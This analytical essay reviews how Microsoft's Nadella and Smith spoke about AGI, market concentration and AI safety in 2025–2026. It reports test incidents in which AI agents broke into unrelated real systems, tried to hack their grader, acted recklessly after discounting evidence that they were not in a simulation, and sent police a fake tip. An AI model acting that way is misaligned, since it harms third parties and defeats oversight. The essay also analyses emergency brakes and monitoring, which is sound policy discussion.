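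At Ignite, however, Nadella asked what would happen "if intelligence has network effects" and did not claim that it does. There was also evidence against a single winner. In June The Wall Street Journal counted three companies building the most advanced proprietary models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic faced the prospect of a prolonged price war. Microsoft was considering hosting a version of DeepSeek, a very cheap Chinese model, which would have added to the pressure. A company about to dominate the economy would not usually have to cut its prices. This evidence still favored his 2025 forecast, though a model that learned continuously from all its users could change that quickly.

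Nadella continued to discuss AGI mainly in terms of its effects on the economy. In 2025, the worst economic outcomes he discussed at any length were investors losing money on data centres or the public refusing to let companies deploy AI. By late 2026, he was warning that most firms, wages and democratic politics might not survive it.

### An argument that suits Microsoft

Microsoft's chief executive has a commercial reason to tell companies not to depend on a few AI laboratories. Microsoft sells its own models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the software that chooses between them. Its cloud business, Azure, had passed $100 billion in revenue by October 2026, and customers were paying for more than 30 million seats of its Copilot office assistant, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy*. Both businesses would suffer if customers went straight to OpenAI or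 Anthropic for finished office work. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) called the June essay a rebuke to the two laboratories and listed Microsoft among the companies that could lose business to them.

The timing also looks convenient. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Microsoft lacked a competitive frontier model and had decided to help turn models into cheap commodities. In December, Nadella wrote that most office tasks don't need the smartest model. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found this argument strong but convenient for the company that offers Copilot.

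His solution could create a new dependence, too. In June Thompson asked Nadella whether the deep customisation he was promoting was possible only with Microsoft's own models, and Nadella said "That's correct". A manufacturer that followed his advice might stop depending on OpenAI but end up with its tests, records and specialised model all on Microsoft's cloud. Nadella said that companies could also adapt an open-weight model elsewhere and bring it into Copilot, so they wouldn't be completely locked in. But switching was not always as easy as he suggested. He told Thompson that Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could run on several companies' models, but Thompson later noted that Microsoft's documentation still described it as using Anthropic's.

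A Microsoft spokesman replied to the Journal that Nadella's campaign was not a "zero-sum game" and that the company would keep supporting its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. A better reply is that Microsoft would also profit from the outcome Nadella warned about if OpenAI were the winner. Nadella told Thompson that OpenAI might go public as a trillion-dollar company, which would make a stake the size of Microsoft's in October 2025 worth about $270 billion. An executive who cared only about that investment would have little reason to publicly warn against depending on OpenAI.

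Nadella's commercial motive also doesn't make him wrong. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* calls the essay "a platform argument from the CEO of Microsoft" but still treats the risk as real. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, likewise thinks an economy with many AI owners would be more stable and would conveniently make Microsoft the "control plane", the layer that decides which model does what.

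Nadella's remedy reflects Microsoft's interests more clearly than his warning does, because it emphasises software that Microsoft sells. Governments could also limit concentration by blocking mergers, requiring AI companies to let customers take their data and specialised models elsewhere, or taxing unusually large profits and sharing the proceeds. Those measures could apply to Microsoft as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nadella's practical advice is still useful because a company can check it without trusting him. It can write its own tests and compare a cheap model with an expensive one, and it can do both on a cloud run by one of Microsoft's competitors.

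## Autumn 2026: both leaders call for emergency brakes

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that AI models they were testing had broken into real computer systems outside the tests. By mid-October, Nadella and Smith had both called for an emergency brake. Later that month, Nadella told an interviewer that "alignment seems elusive".

### Break-ins during tests

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and that the swarm also tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

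Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. Its testers had given the models cybersecurity exercises and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies*).

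Anthropic's chief executive thought the industry had been lucky. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He proposed three steps to slow it down:

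1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

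He did not want companies to stop training models, but they would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

### What Nadella endorsed in September

Nadella replied on X on 13 September that any pursuit of superintelligence had to start from the principle that AI which doesn't help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing". Here he used "superintelligence" in its usual sense, for something companies were trying to build but had not yet built.

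Taken literally, this is a strong commitment to give up on superintelligence if nobody can find a way to control it. But Nadella did not say what evidence would show that control had failed, or who would then decide to stop.

He was more supportive of pacing than his earlier enthusiasm for AI might suggest. He wrote that Microsoft welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal", and he also welcomed embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's steps. He wanted the industry to turn such ideas into working mechanisms instead of "just talk". However, the long extracts from his post that Free Press Journal published contain no promise to slow any Microsoft project or to let evaluators into the company, and no support for a limit on how fast models improve.

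Nadella also insisted that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology, and that countries, academics and the rest of the industry needed a say. This fits badly with an agreement on pace among the few companies at the frontier, though it would fit a wider agreement negotiated by governments. He wanted open models to thrive alongside closed ones. A company can delay the release of an open model, but once thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can slow it down or take it back.

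Pacing would hurt Microsoft less than it would hurt Anthropic. In November, Nadella said that Microsoft could trail the frontier using far less computing power (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*). A company that plans to follow loses little if the leaders slow down. But Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI and rented computers to frontier companies, so a long slowdown could have hurt it in other ways.

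### A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models

The day after Nadella's post, the Microsoft AI division published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It would bar the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft asked the public to comment on the draft.

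The rule against resisting shutdown fills a gap in Smith's 2023 plan, which barely addressed whether a system would let people stop it. Writing the rule is easier than training a model to follow it, including in situations the trainers never thought of, which is the alignment problem again. The code can help by giving outsiders a definite commitment to test Microsoft's models against.

The code also wouldn't cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models that many Microsoft customers use. Suleyman, whose division wrote the code, told Fortune that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. According to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), this would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. His request is more concrete than Nadella's because an outsider could check whether a laboratory had complied.

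### October: trust the model least

On 10 October Nadella published a long article on X about what companies should do with advanced AI they can't fully trust. He set alignment aside as a hard problem and advised companies, in the meantime, to "trust the model the least" and assume that any advanced model might be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down in the middle of a task, and compared this to an emergency brake. He added that a supplier's assurances do not relieve a company of this responsibility.

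Nadella called models "insider risks", a term that security departments use for employees whose access to important systems could let them do damage. He meant that any capable worker with access can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence, not that models are malicious, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions".

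In 2023 he had proposed a different safeguard. According to Fortune, he told CBS that people should use AI only for work they already understood well and could take over if something went wrong, and that they should discuss this "before we even talk about alignment". By 2026 companies were using models for work that few of their staff could check quickly, so that limit no longer applied in most cases and the remaining safeguard was the ability to stop the model.

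Being able to stop a model is useful only if someone notices that it needs stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of them harmful. An alarm catches nine of the ten, but also goes off for one in every thousand harmless tasks. The staff will get about 1,009 alarms a day, 1,000 of them false. If they stop the agent every time, the agents become much less useful. If they get used to ignoring the alarm, they won't stop the harmful tasks it catches.

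The summer's incidents suggest this is a real weakness. Anthropic could presumably have switched off its models at any moment, but a tester who believes an attack is simulated has no reason to stop it.

Nadella distrusts models, but he also dislikes some safety measures. In July he complained to Microsoft engineers that Anthropic's Fable refused "any random thing" and asked when they had last had a creation tool that was "so editorially controlled", according to Tolomia (2026). This complaint is compatible with his October article. He objected to Anthropic deciding what a user may ask, and in October he wanted the company that uses a model to decide what the model may do. In his words, companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

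That division makes sense for most businesses, because a hospital knows more than Anthropic does about what an AI system should be allowed to do there. It doesn't work when the customer is dangerous, because a criminal running a model would also be authorised to use the emergency brake but wouldn't want to. Refusals built into the model are one of the few safeguards that still apply then, at least when the criminal can't remove them.

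### "Alignment seems elusive"

Nadella was more direct about the underlying problem in an interview that the news site Semafor published on 21 October. He said that scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more computing power and data, had worked much better than he would have imagined in 2018. But "alignment seems elusive", he said, and he hoped that researchers would eventually find a solution (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*).

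Scaling laws mean that a company can fairly reliably make a model more capable by spending more money on computers. There is no comparable method for alignment, where doubling the budget might produce a breakthrough or nothing. As long as this is true, capability is likely to advance faster than alignment. But Nadella added that scaling laws are only an empirical finding, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, so they could also stop working.

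President Trump had ordered the federal government to use the word "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Asked about the word in the same interview, Nadella called it "as good a name as anything". When he uses it from October onwards, he may therefore mean any advanced AI, and his remarks about controlling superintelligence are not necessarily predictions that AI far beyond human ability is close.

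On 18 November Nadella went further at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. If alignment doesn't happen, he said, "we are in a world of hurt". He also said that models whose reasoning people can't read should be banned. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot a bad plan. Such a ban would stop developers from letting a model reason in a form that only machines can use, even if that made the model cheaper or more capable.

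This ban was the strictest rule either man proposed in these months, because it would stop companies from building a certain kind of model. It would preserve useful evidence about what models are doing, but that evidence could still mislead. Nadella had acknowledged in his October article that nobody knows how to make a model's output reliably faithful, so the reasoning a model writes down may not be what leads to its answer.

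Much of the DealBook interview was about ordinary software. Microsoft's Outlook email service had gone down the week before, and Nadella told CNBC later on the day of the interview that the company should have done more testing. He expected more outages across the industry because AI now finds flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. He said a fix to a critical bank system used to get a week of testing, but companies now have to install fixes immediately because attackers exploit flaws as soon as they come to light. Three critical fixes for widely shared software had come out on the day he spoke.

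An emergency brake inside the bank would not stop this, because the attacker is running a different copy of the model elsewhere. The outage also shows how hard it is to build a dependable safeguard. Nadella told CNBC that Microsoft should have built "bulkheads", the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship from sinking all of it, so that one fault could not become a global failure. Microsoft missed this in its email service, and it could also miss something in an AI brake.

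### Smith's three measures

Smith made his proposals on the BBC's *Big Boss Interview* podcast, which came out on 11 October, the day after Nadella's article. He said AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and repeated his old description of it as a tool and a weapon. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, lists three measures:

1. **An emergency brake.** It would cover any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Both the companies that run the models and the cloud services underneath would have one.
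2. **Incident reports.** If AI agents "break loose" and get into someone's systems, the law would require a report, and the victims would have to be told, as they already are after a data breach.
3. **Government sign-off.** Government evaluators would approve frontier models before release. Smith called this the biggest and most important measure, although Constantin describes him as raising the question of *whether* they should do so, which is a little weaker than demanding it.

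Smith supported this by comparing AI to household products. He said that washing machines and cartons of milk have to meet more safety rules than AI does, and that "we know how to do this for other products."

Smith's comparison with milk works well as a complaint about the current law, but less well as a guide to writing a new one. Milk inspectors know which bacteria to look for and how many are too many, and milk doesn't change when an inspector is present. Evaluators have no agreed list of everything that can go wrong with a frontier model, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Aircraft, which Smith also mentioned, are a better comparison because they are complicated and regulators certify each design before airlines can use it. But engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, and AI developers have no similar way to predict when a model's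 judgement will fail.

Two days later, on the eve of an international AI summit in Dublin, Smith told reporters that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" that the public could have confidence in. He also said companies had to do more themselves, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### What changed from 2023

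Smith's first plan required brakes for AI that controlled what Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) calls "designated critical infrastructure". It also required licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. Some of the 2026 proposals repeat this plan and some extend it, but the three measures leave out two of its requirements.

| | 2023 | October 2026 | Change |
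|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a brake | AI that controls designated critical infrastructure | AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices | Wider |
| Who has the brake | The operator and the data centre | The company running the model and the cloud service | Repeated |
| Approval before release | Licence to deploy the most capable models | Sign-off by government evaluators | Mostly repeated |
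| Telling victims of a break-in | Not one of the plan's five points | Legal duty | New |
| Large training runs | Developer might have to notify the regulator | Not one of the three measures | Missing |
| Data centres | Licence required for powerful models | Not one of the three measures | Missing |
| Where the rules apply | First the United States, then like-minded countries | Worldwide, with Britain in the lead | Wider |

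The addition of autonomous devices matters most for machines that are dangerous mainly in large numbers. A single delivery robot can't black out a region, so the 2023 criteria, which required the potential for large-scale harm, probably wouldn't have covered it. The new wording clearly covers self-driving cars, and a faulty update to 100,000 of them could injure thousands of people in an afternoon.

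Government sign-off got the most attention, but it is close to the "license to deploy" that Smith proposed to the Senate in 2023. He apparently held to the idea for three years while Congress did not act on it. His tone changed more than his policy. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI companies could behave responsibly on child safety and jobs even if no law required it (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). He did not contradict himself in October, since rogue agents are a different subject, but by then he was no longer content to rely on companies' good intentions.

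### Would these measures have prevented the break-ins?

Smith's proposals followed the test incidents, but read in their ordinary sense, they would have done little about those incidents.

The brake would not have applied, because the models were doing cybersecurity exercises and similar work on ordinary computers, not controlling infrastructure or autonomous devices. A government could solve this by defining the brake more broadly. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, describes it simply as a way to halt potentially harmful activity. Nadella already wants a broader brake, covering every advanced model a company deploys.

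Approval before release would not have helped either, because a company has to test a model before anyone can approve it. Smith's 2023 licence to deploy had the same gap, which was more serious by 2026, when AI was doing much more of the work of building new AI.

Incident reports would have applied, but only after the event. They would still be valuable, because a company that learns how an agent got in can close the hole before a criminal uses it. But Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had been its own, and companies can't do that if only the victim is told what happened. The law should therefore also require a report to a regulator who can publish the lessons. It would need a deadline and a definition of an incident too. In October, Anthropic said that one of its models had sent the police a fake tip about a murder during testing. A narrow definition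 might not have covered this, because no one's computer was broken into.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Smith's sign-off resembles the testing principle. His list had no equivalent of the embedded evaluators or the speed limit, the two principles aimed most directly at what happens before release. Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators in September, so Microsoft could add them to Smith's list without reversing its position.

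### "Regulation without transparent or complete rules"

Three months before Smith asked for government sign-off, he had complained about how the American government was already exercising similar control over AI models. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. Both restrictions soon eased.

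Smith thought the government had been right to act on what it knew about Fable, and he agreed that frontier models need assessment before release. He objected that officials had only one tool and that their rules were not public. "Without rules, businesses can't plan", he told Nolan (2026) in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. A June executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models and deliberately avoided licensing, but officials had shown that they would coerce a company that declined to cooperate. They had not published how they would choose which models to review or which partners to trust.

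This is a good argument for legislation even for someone who cares only about business. Microsoft sells American AI to foreign customers, some of whom had just seen a model become unavailable overnight, and Smith said foreign customers would not buy without "certainty of supply". A law with published criteria would reassure them. It would also be safer than improvising, because developers could prepare for a known test and officials would not have to stretch a law written for other purposes.

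Smith told Nolan that the government should not be "heavy-handed" but should have "enough of a touch" to do what is necessary. He did not say what should happen when these aims conflict, for example when evaluators need three more months to study a model that is already earning money for a rival.

### Why Smith chose London

Smith wanted Britain to lead because of its AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government set up to test AI models. "They are the best" at this, he said. He also said that people in Washington don't look at London the way they look at Brussels, which he considered a strength. Smith had interviewed Sunak about how governments can keep up with AI in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons.

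The institute already has access to models before release, but only because developers allow it. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give their models to the institute and its American counterpart for testing. The two institutes can tell a developer about problems they find, but under a voluntary agreement they can't refuse permission to release the model, as they could if their sign-off were required.

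The European Union has more of the power that Smith's plan needs than Britain does. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). Smith chose London for its better testers, despite the EU's stronger law, and had a practical reason to do so because rules that Washington resents will not become global. But the choice also suits Microsoft, which would rather help design new rules than obey existing ones. The obvious solution is to combine British testing with a legal power to block a release. For models built in America, that power would work best in American law.

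### What governments did next

In early October, technology leaders had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at a summit hosted by President Trump. Companies that sign it set and police their own security controls and face no penalties for breaking it. Smith called such voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. Sunil thought Nadella was also pushing back against Trump's call for self-regulation when he asked for stronger industry standards, though those can be voluntary too.

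Britain came closest to taking up Smith's suggestion. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This overlaps with all of Smith's measures. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, December 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*), so the institute that Smith praised has no legal backing for now.

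The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents as soon as December, according to Reuters (December 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so doesn't cover models under test, as The Next Web (October 2026) noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force, like Smith's sign-off, doesn't apply to models while they are being tested.

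By early December, no government had adopted the whole of Smith's plan. Two months is very little time to pass a law, so this reflects the slow pace of government more than the merits of his ideas. That slowness is also a reason to be uneasy about a danger that Amodei expected within 6 to 12 months.

### An unsolved problem or a product to make safe

In 2023 both men presented AI as a manageable risk. Smith saw no existential threat in the coming decade, and Nadella suggested that AI would become dangerous only if people let it. Their 2026 statements can reasonably be read in two ways.

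On one reading, Nadella and Smith now admit that the central problem is unsolved. Nadella said so in October and described the consequences of failure in November. He advised companies to assume that the products Microsoft sells them might be compromised, which is unusual advice from a software company to its customers. Smith now said that the technology was advancing faster than safety.

On the other reading, Smith and Nadella still see AI as a product that good engineering and inspection will make safe. Smith talks about milk and washing machines. Nadella compares a model to an employee who needs supervision, and Microsoft sells Agent 365 for supervising AI agents. The company's internal rules take a similar approach. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) identifies dangerous capabilities, assesses how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then applies safeguards. The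 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes stronger reviews before release. These measures are worthwhile, but they assume that the company can assess the risk and that the safeguards will hold.

Both readings are partly right, because the two men accept that alignment is unsolved but think companies can still use AI safely by controlling it from outside. This is probably true of the AI that most companies used in 2026. An AI office assistant, like many people, can do useful work under supervision even if it can't be trusted completely.

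The position gets weaker as models improve. Supervising an employee works because the supervisor roughly understands what the employee is doing and the employee can't make 10,000 copies of himself. Nadella recognised this when he wrote that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, but he did not explain why containment should keep up when, by his own account, alignment has not. The two leaders therefore still treat the AI that companies use now as a "manageable risk", but their view of the more capable AI that Microsoft and others are trying to build is closer to a hope that the risk will become manageable in time.

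Few prominent critics seem to have answered Nadella or Smith directly, but others had already made the main objections to positions like theirs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a matter of doing the job well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls this the "operational excellence" theory and complains that Amodei asserts it without really arguing for it. The objection applies no less to Smith's "we know how to do this for other products", since Amodei at least wants to slow down while researchers learn. It applies less to Nadella, who admits that researchers don't yet have the answer.

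Sam Altman, by contrast, argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some risk and that regulation should be light, according to Sunil. That view is reasonable for most uses of AI, and a badly run sign-off scheme could keep a useful medical model from patients for months. But Altman made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control. Smith's sign-off applies only to frontier models, where such risks are most likely to appear, so someone who generally agrees with Altman could still support it.

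### Neither has addressed extinction

Nadella and Smith have said little about the worst outcomes. Altman named loss of control as a risk he would not accept, and Amodei described a swarm taking over the internet and warned that the damage could grow from there. Nadella's "world of hurt" could mean anything from years of outages to the end of humanity, and he doesn't appear to have said which he meant.

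Smith does not appear to have repeated, revised or withdrawn his 2023 statement about existential risk, although the decade it covered had seven years left and he was now asking for emergency brakes. He may still believe it. Rogue agents that break into companies are reason enough for new rules, even if they could never threaten anyone's life.

Microsoft's framework doesn't settle the matter either. It covers risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. Human extinction would count as both, but so would a badly contaminated water supply. The difference matters because a government can improve the rules after a water supply is contaminated, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction. Smith's duty to report incidents relies on being able to learn from them.

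## Whether the contract shaped what Microsoft's leaders said

Nadella and Smith called for emergency brakes less than six months after the AGI clause apparently ended. While the clause was in force, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI was declared to have reached AGI. Microsoft's leaders therefore stood to gain from calling AGI distant or badly defined, or from setting a very high bar for it. Between them they did all three, which raises the suspicion that the clause was part of the reason.

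The contract could have shaped what both men said without either of them lying. People with a financial stake in a question often come to believe the answer that benefits them, and even an honest executive chooses which of his beliefs to mention.

### Who has suspected it

Elon Musk came closest to making the accusation when he sued OpenAI in February 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's board would decide whether a model was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. Musk argued that Microsoft had an "enormous financial interest" in the board deciding that a model was not AGI, and that a board chosen with Microsoft's help would have "every reason to delay" deciding that one was. He wrote that AGI would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*.

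M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, called this "not the worst argument" but noted that Musk had conflicts of interest too. Musk had founded a competing AI company, xAI, the year before.

Musk accused the board of planning to put off a decision, but he did not accuse Nadella or Smith of slanting their public remarks. The press connected the contract to Nadella's remarks in mid-2025. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that discussed Nadella's podcast remark alongside the dispute over the clause. The remark had stunned some OpenAI officials, because Altman had once described Nadella as an "AGI believer". Trencseni (2025), in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, argued more broadly that all three men are "shaped by the positions they occupy".

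An executive's remark on a podcast doesn't bind a board, judge or panel, so calling AGI distant would have protected Microsoft only a little, perhaps by making investors doubt an early declaration. Calling it close could have done real damage, because opponents can quote a company's own words against it in court. Musk did something like this in his complaint. The "Sparks" paper, by Microsoft researchers, had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI, and Musk quoted it to argue that OpenAI had already reached the threshold. The clause therefore gave Nadella and Smith a good reason not to call any model AGI, and a weaker reason to say AGI was distant.

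### Three other explanations

Nadella and Smith may simply have believed what they said.

Microsoft's leaders may also have talked about growth and adoption because Microsoft makes money when companies adopt AI. Nadella told Patel that AI workloads were "manna from heaven" for companies that rent out computing. By April 2026 Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, according to eWeek. Kevin Okemwa of Windows Central describes Nadella as more interested in real-world impact than in AGI hype, and emphasizing that impact also helps sell office software.

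Or they may have wanted to keep people calm. Customers are more likely to buy AI, and regulators less likely to restrict it, if the company's leaders don't sound frightened.

All of these could be partly true, but each would leave a different pattern.

| Main reason | Timing | Audience | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI clause | Most sceptical during contract talks, much less so after April 2026 | OpenAI, investors, possible judges | Attacks on definitions and declarations of AGI |
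| Belief | Changes as AI changes | Same views in private as in public | Technical reasons, including inconvenient ones |
| Selling AI | Much the same before and after April 2026 | Customers and investors | Usefulness, growth, adoption |
| Reassurance | Calmest when the news is alarming | Reporters, customers, regulators | AI is manageable with sensible rules |

### The statements beside the contract

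| Date | What they said | What AGI could have cost Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft makes AGI the goal of its work with OpenAI | Any claim to AGI itself |
| November 2023 | Smith rules out AGI within 12 months | Later models and perhaps existing ones, but probably only if OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion |
| February 2025 | Nadella dismisses self-declared AGI and proposes the growth test | The same as in November 2023 |
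| October 2025 | Nadella doubts that AGI, as the contract defines it, will come soon | Exclusivity, research methods and revenue share, but not models |
| February 2026 | Nadella says AGI is not "anywhere close" | The same as in October 2025 |
| June 2026 | Nadella fears models that "eat everything they see" | Nothing on the published terms, unless the October terms on research survived |
| October–November 2026 | Both want emergency brakes, and Nadella calls alignment "elusive" and himself "AGI-pilled" | The same as in June 2026 |

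In the table, the dismissive remarks about AGI all come before April 2026 and the alarmed ones all come after it. At first sight, this supports the suspicion that the contract shaped what Microsoft's leaders said.

The 2019 entry doesn't fit the idea that the contract shaped what Microsoft's leaders said, because Microsoft praised AGI as a goal while its contract excluded AGI. Microsoft also let its researchers publish "Sparks" in 2023, which a company determined to deny AGI would be unlikely to do. But AGI seemed very distant in 2019, so praising it then carried little risk. Nadella's statements after the clause began to matter are better evidence.

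### Nadella's remark in February 2025

Nadella made his "benchmark hacking" remark less than eight weeks after OpenAI announced its restructuring on 27 December 2024, while the two companies disagreed over what Microsoft should get for consenting to it. His complaint about companies "self-claiming" AGI also fits the clause, because OpenAI's power to do that worried Microsoft.

However, the profit definition already protected Microsoft, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Landymore suggests that this protection had a gap. He writes that the contract called the profit test "sufficient AGI" and that OpenAI could "also" declare that it had met this test, which sounds like an additional way to declare AGI rather than a condition for every declaration. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The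 Information's "only when" wording suggests that any declaration had to meet the profit test, so it is unclear how exposed Microsoft was.

Microsoft also had a much stronger way to put pressure on OpenAI than a podcast. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that its 2019 investment came with approval rights over major changes at OpenAI. The restructuring needed Microsoft's approval, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring, so Nadella could delay both without discussing AGI publicly.

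The growth test would have been useless in a legal dispute. None of the published accounts of the contract mentions economic growth, and a judge deciding whether a system could outperform people would have no reason to consider it. Nadella proposed the test when answering a question about Microsoft's AI revenue, not about OpenAI. He had also brought up low growth with Inskeep in December 2023, a year before the restructuring talks became public. Either a wish to sell AI or a sincere interest in growth explains the test better than the clause does.

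In the same interview, Nadella also told Patel that today's cognitive labour could probably be automated. This could have hurt Microsoft, because OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted it if they ever had to argue that a system outperformed people at most valuable work. An executive choosing his words to protect the licence would have left it out.

### October 2025: Nadella mentions the contract himself

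Nadella's answer on the 29 October earnings call is the closest documented link between the clause and a public statement. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported that he felt "pretty good" about AI's progress but doubted that AGI as defined "by us in our contract" would arrive soon.

This shows that he had the contract in mind, but not that it had changed his opinion. Investors wanted to know how long Microsoft's rights would last, and answering them honestly meant using the contract's definition of AGI. He also had little left to bargain for, since the companies had announced their new agreement the day before.

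Nadella had told TBPN on the day of the announcement that he and Altman agreed the term AGI had become "nonsensical", according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). This is Nadella's account of Altman's view, but if it is accurate, it helps Nadella's case, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI.

In the same interview he set a very high bar for coding, asking whether AI agents could produce work as trustworthy as the output of a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the computer. Because compilers make mistakes very rarely and human programmers often do, a coding agent could beat every programmer at Microsoft and still fail this test. That standard was convenient four months after the press reported that OpenAI might use a coding agent to declare AGI, but it was also natural to mention at the software developers' conference where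 he was speaking.

Microsoft's conduct in the negotiations is more revealing than the interviews. Landymore reports that Microsoft would not approve the restructuring unless it kept exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. It got access, but not exclusive access. The analyst Zeus Kerravala, quoted in Nolan's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (2025), thought Microsoft had given up exclusivity in cloud computing in return for "technological certainty and long-term IP access".

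Fear of a false declaration explains why Microsoft wanted an independent panel, but not fully why it also wanted rights to models built after the panel had confirmed AGI, since those rights are valuable mainly if real AGI might arrive before they expire in 2032.

Nadella could still have been sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such rights would be worth $500 billion if AGI arrived in time, and that he put the chance of this at 10%. Their expected value to Microsoft would be $50 billion, easily enough to justify a long negotiation even if he thought AGI was unlikely to arrive in time. But his talk of "AGI hype" made the company sound less interested in AGI than it was.

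### What changed after April 2026

Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026) relayed Nadella's "anywhere close" remark on 3 February, while the panel was still in place. The clause apparently ended on 27 April, and by November Nadella was "AGI-pilled".

If the clause had been holding him back, he should have started talking differently about AGI soon after it ended, but he didn't do so for almost seven months. During that time, AI agents broke into real companies and AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems. These events would have changed the minds of many people who had no contract with OpenAI.

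Competition had changed too. In June 2026 Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft now faced "a lot more competition", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His warning that a few models would take other companies' business came less than two weeks later. But the fear was older. The Next Web reported from the Musk trial that he had feared that Microsoft would become the next IBM. IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with much of the profit. Nadella already feared losing out to a partner, so he had reason to worry about AI companies whether or not the contract ended.

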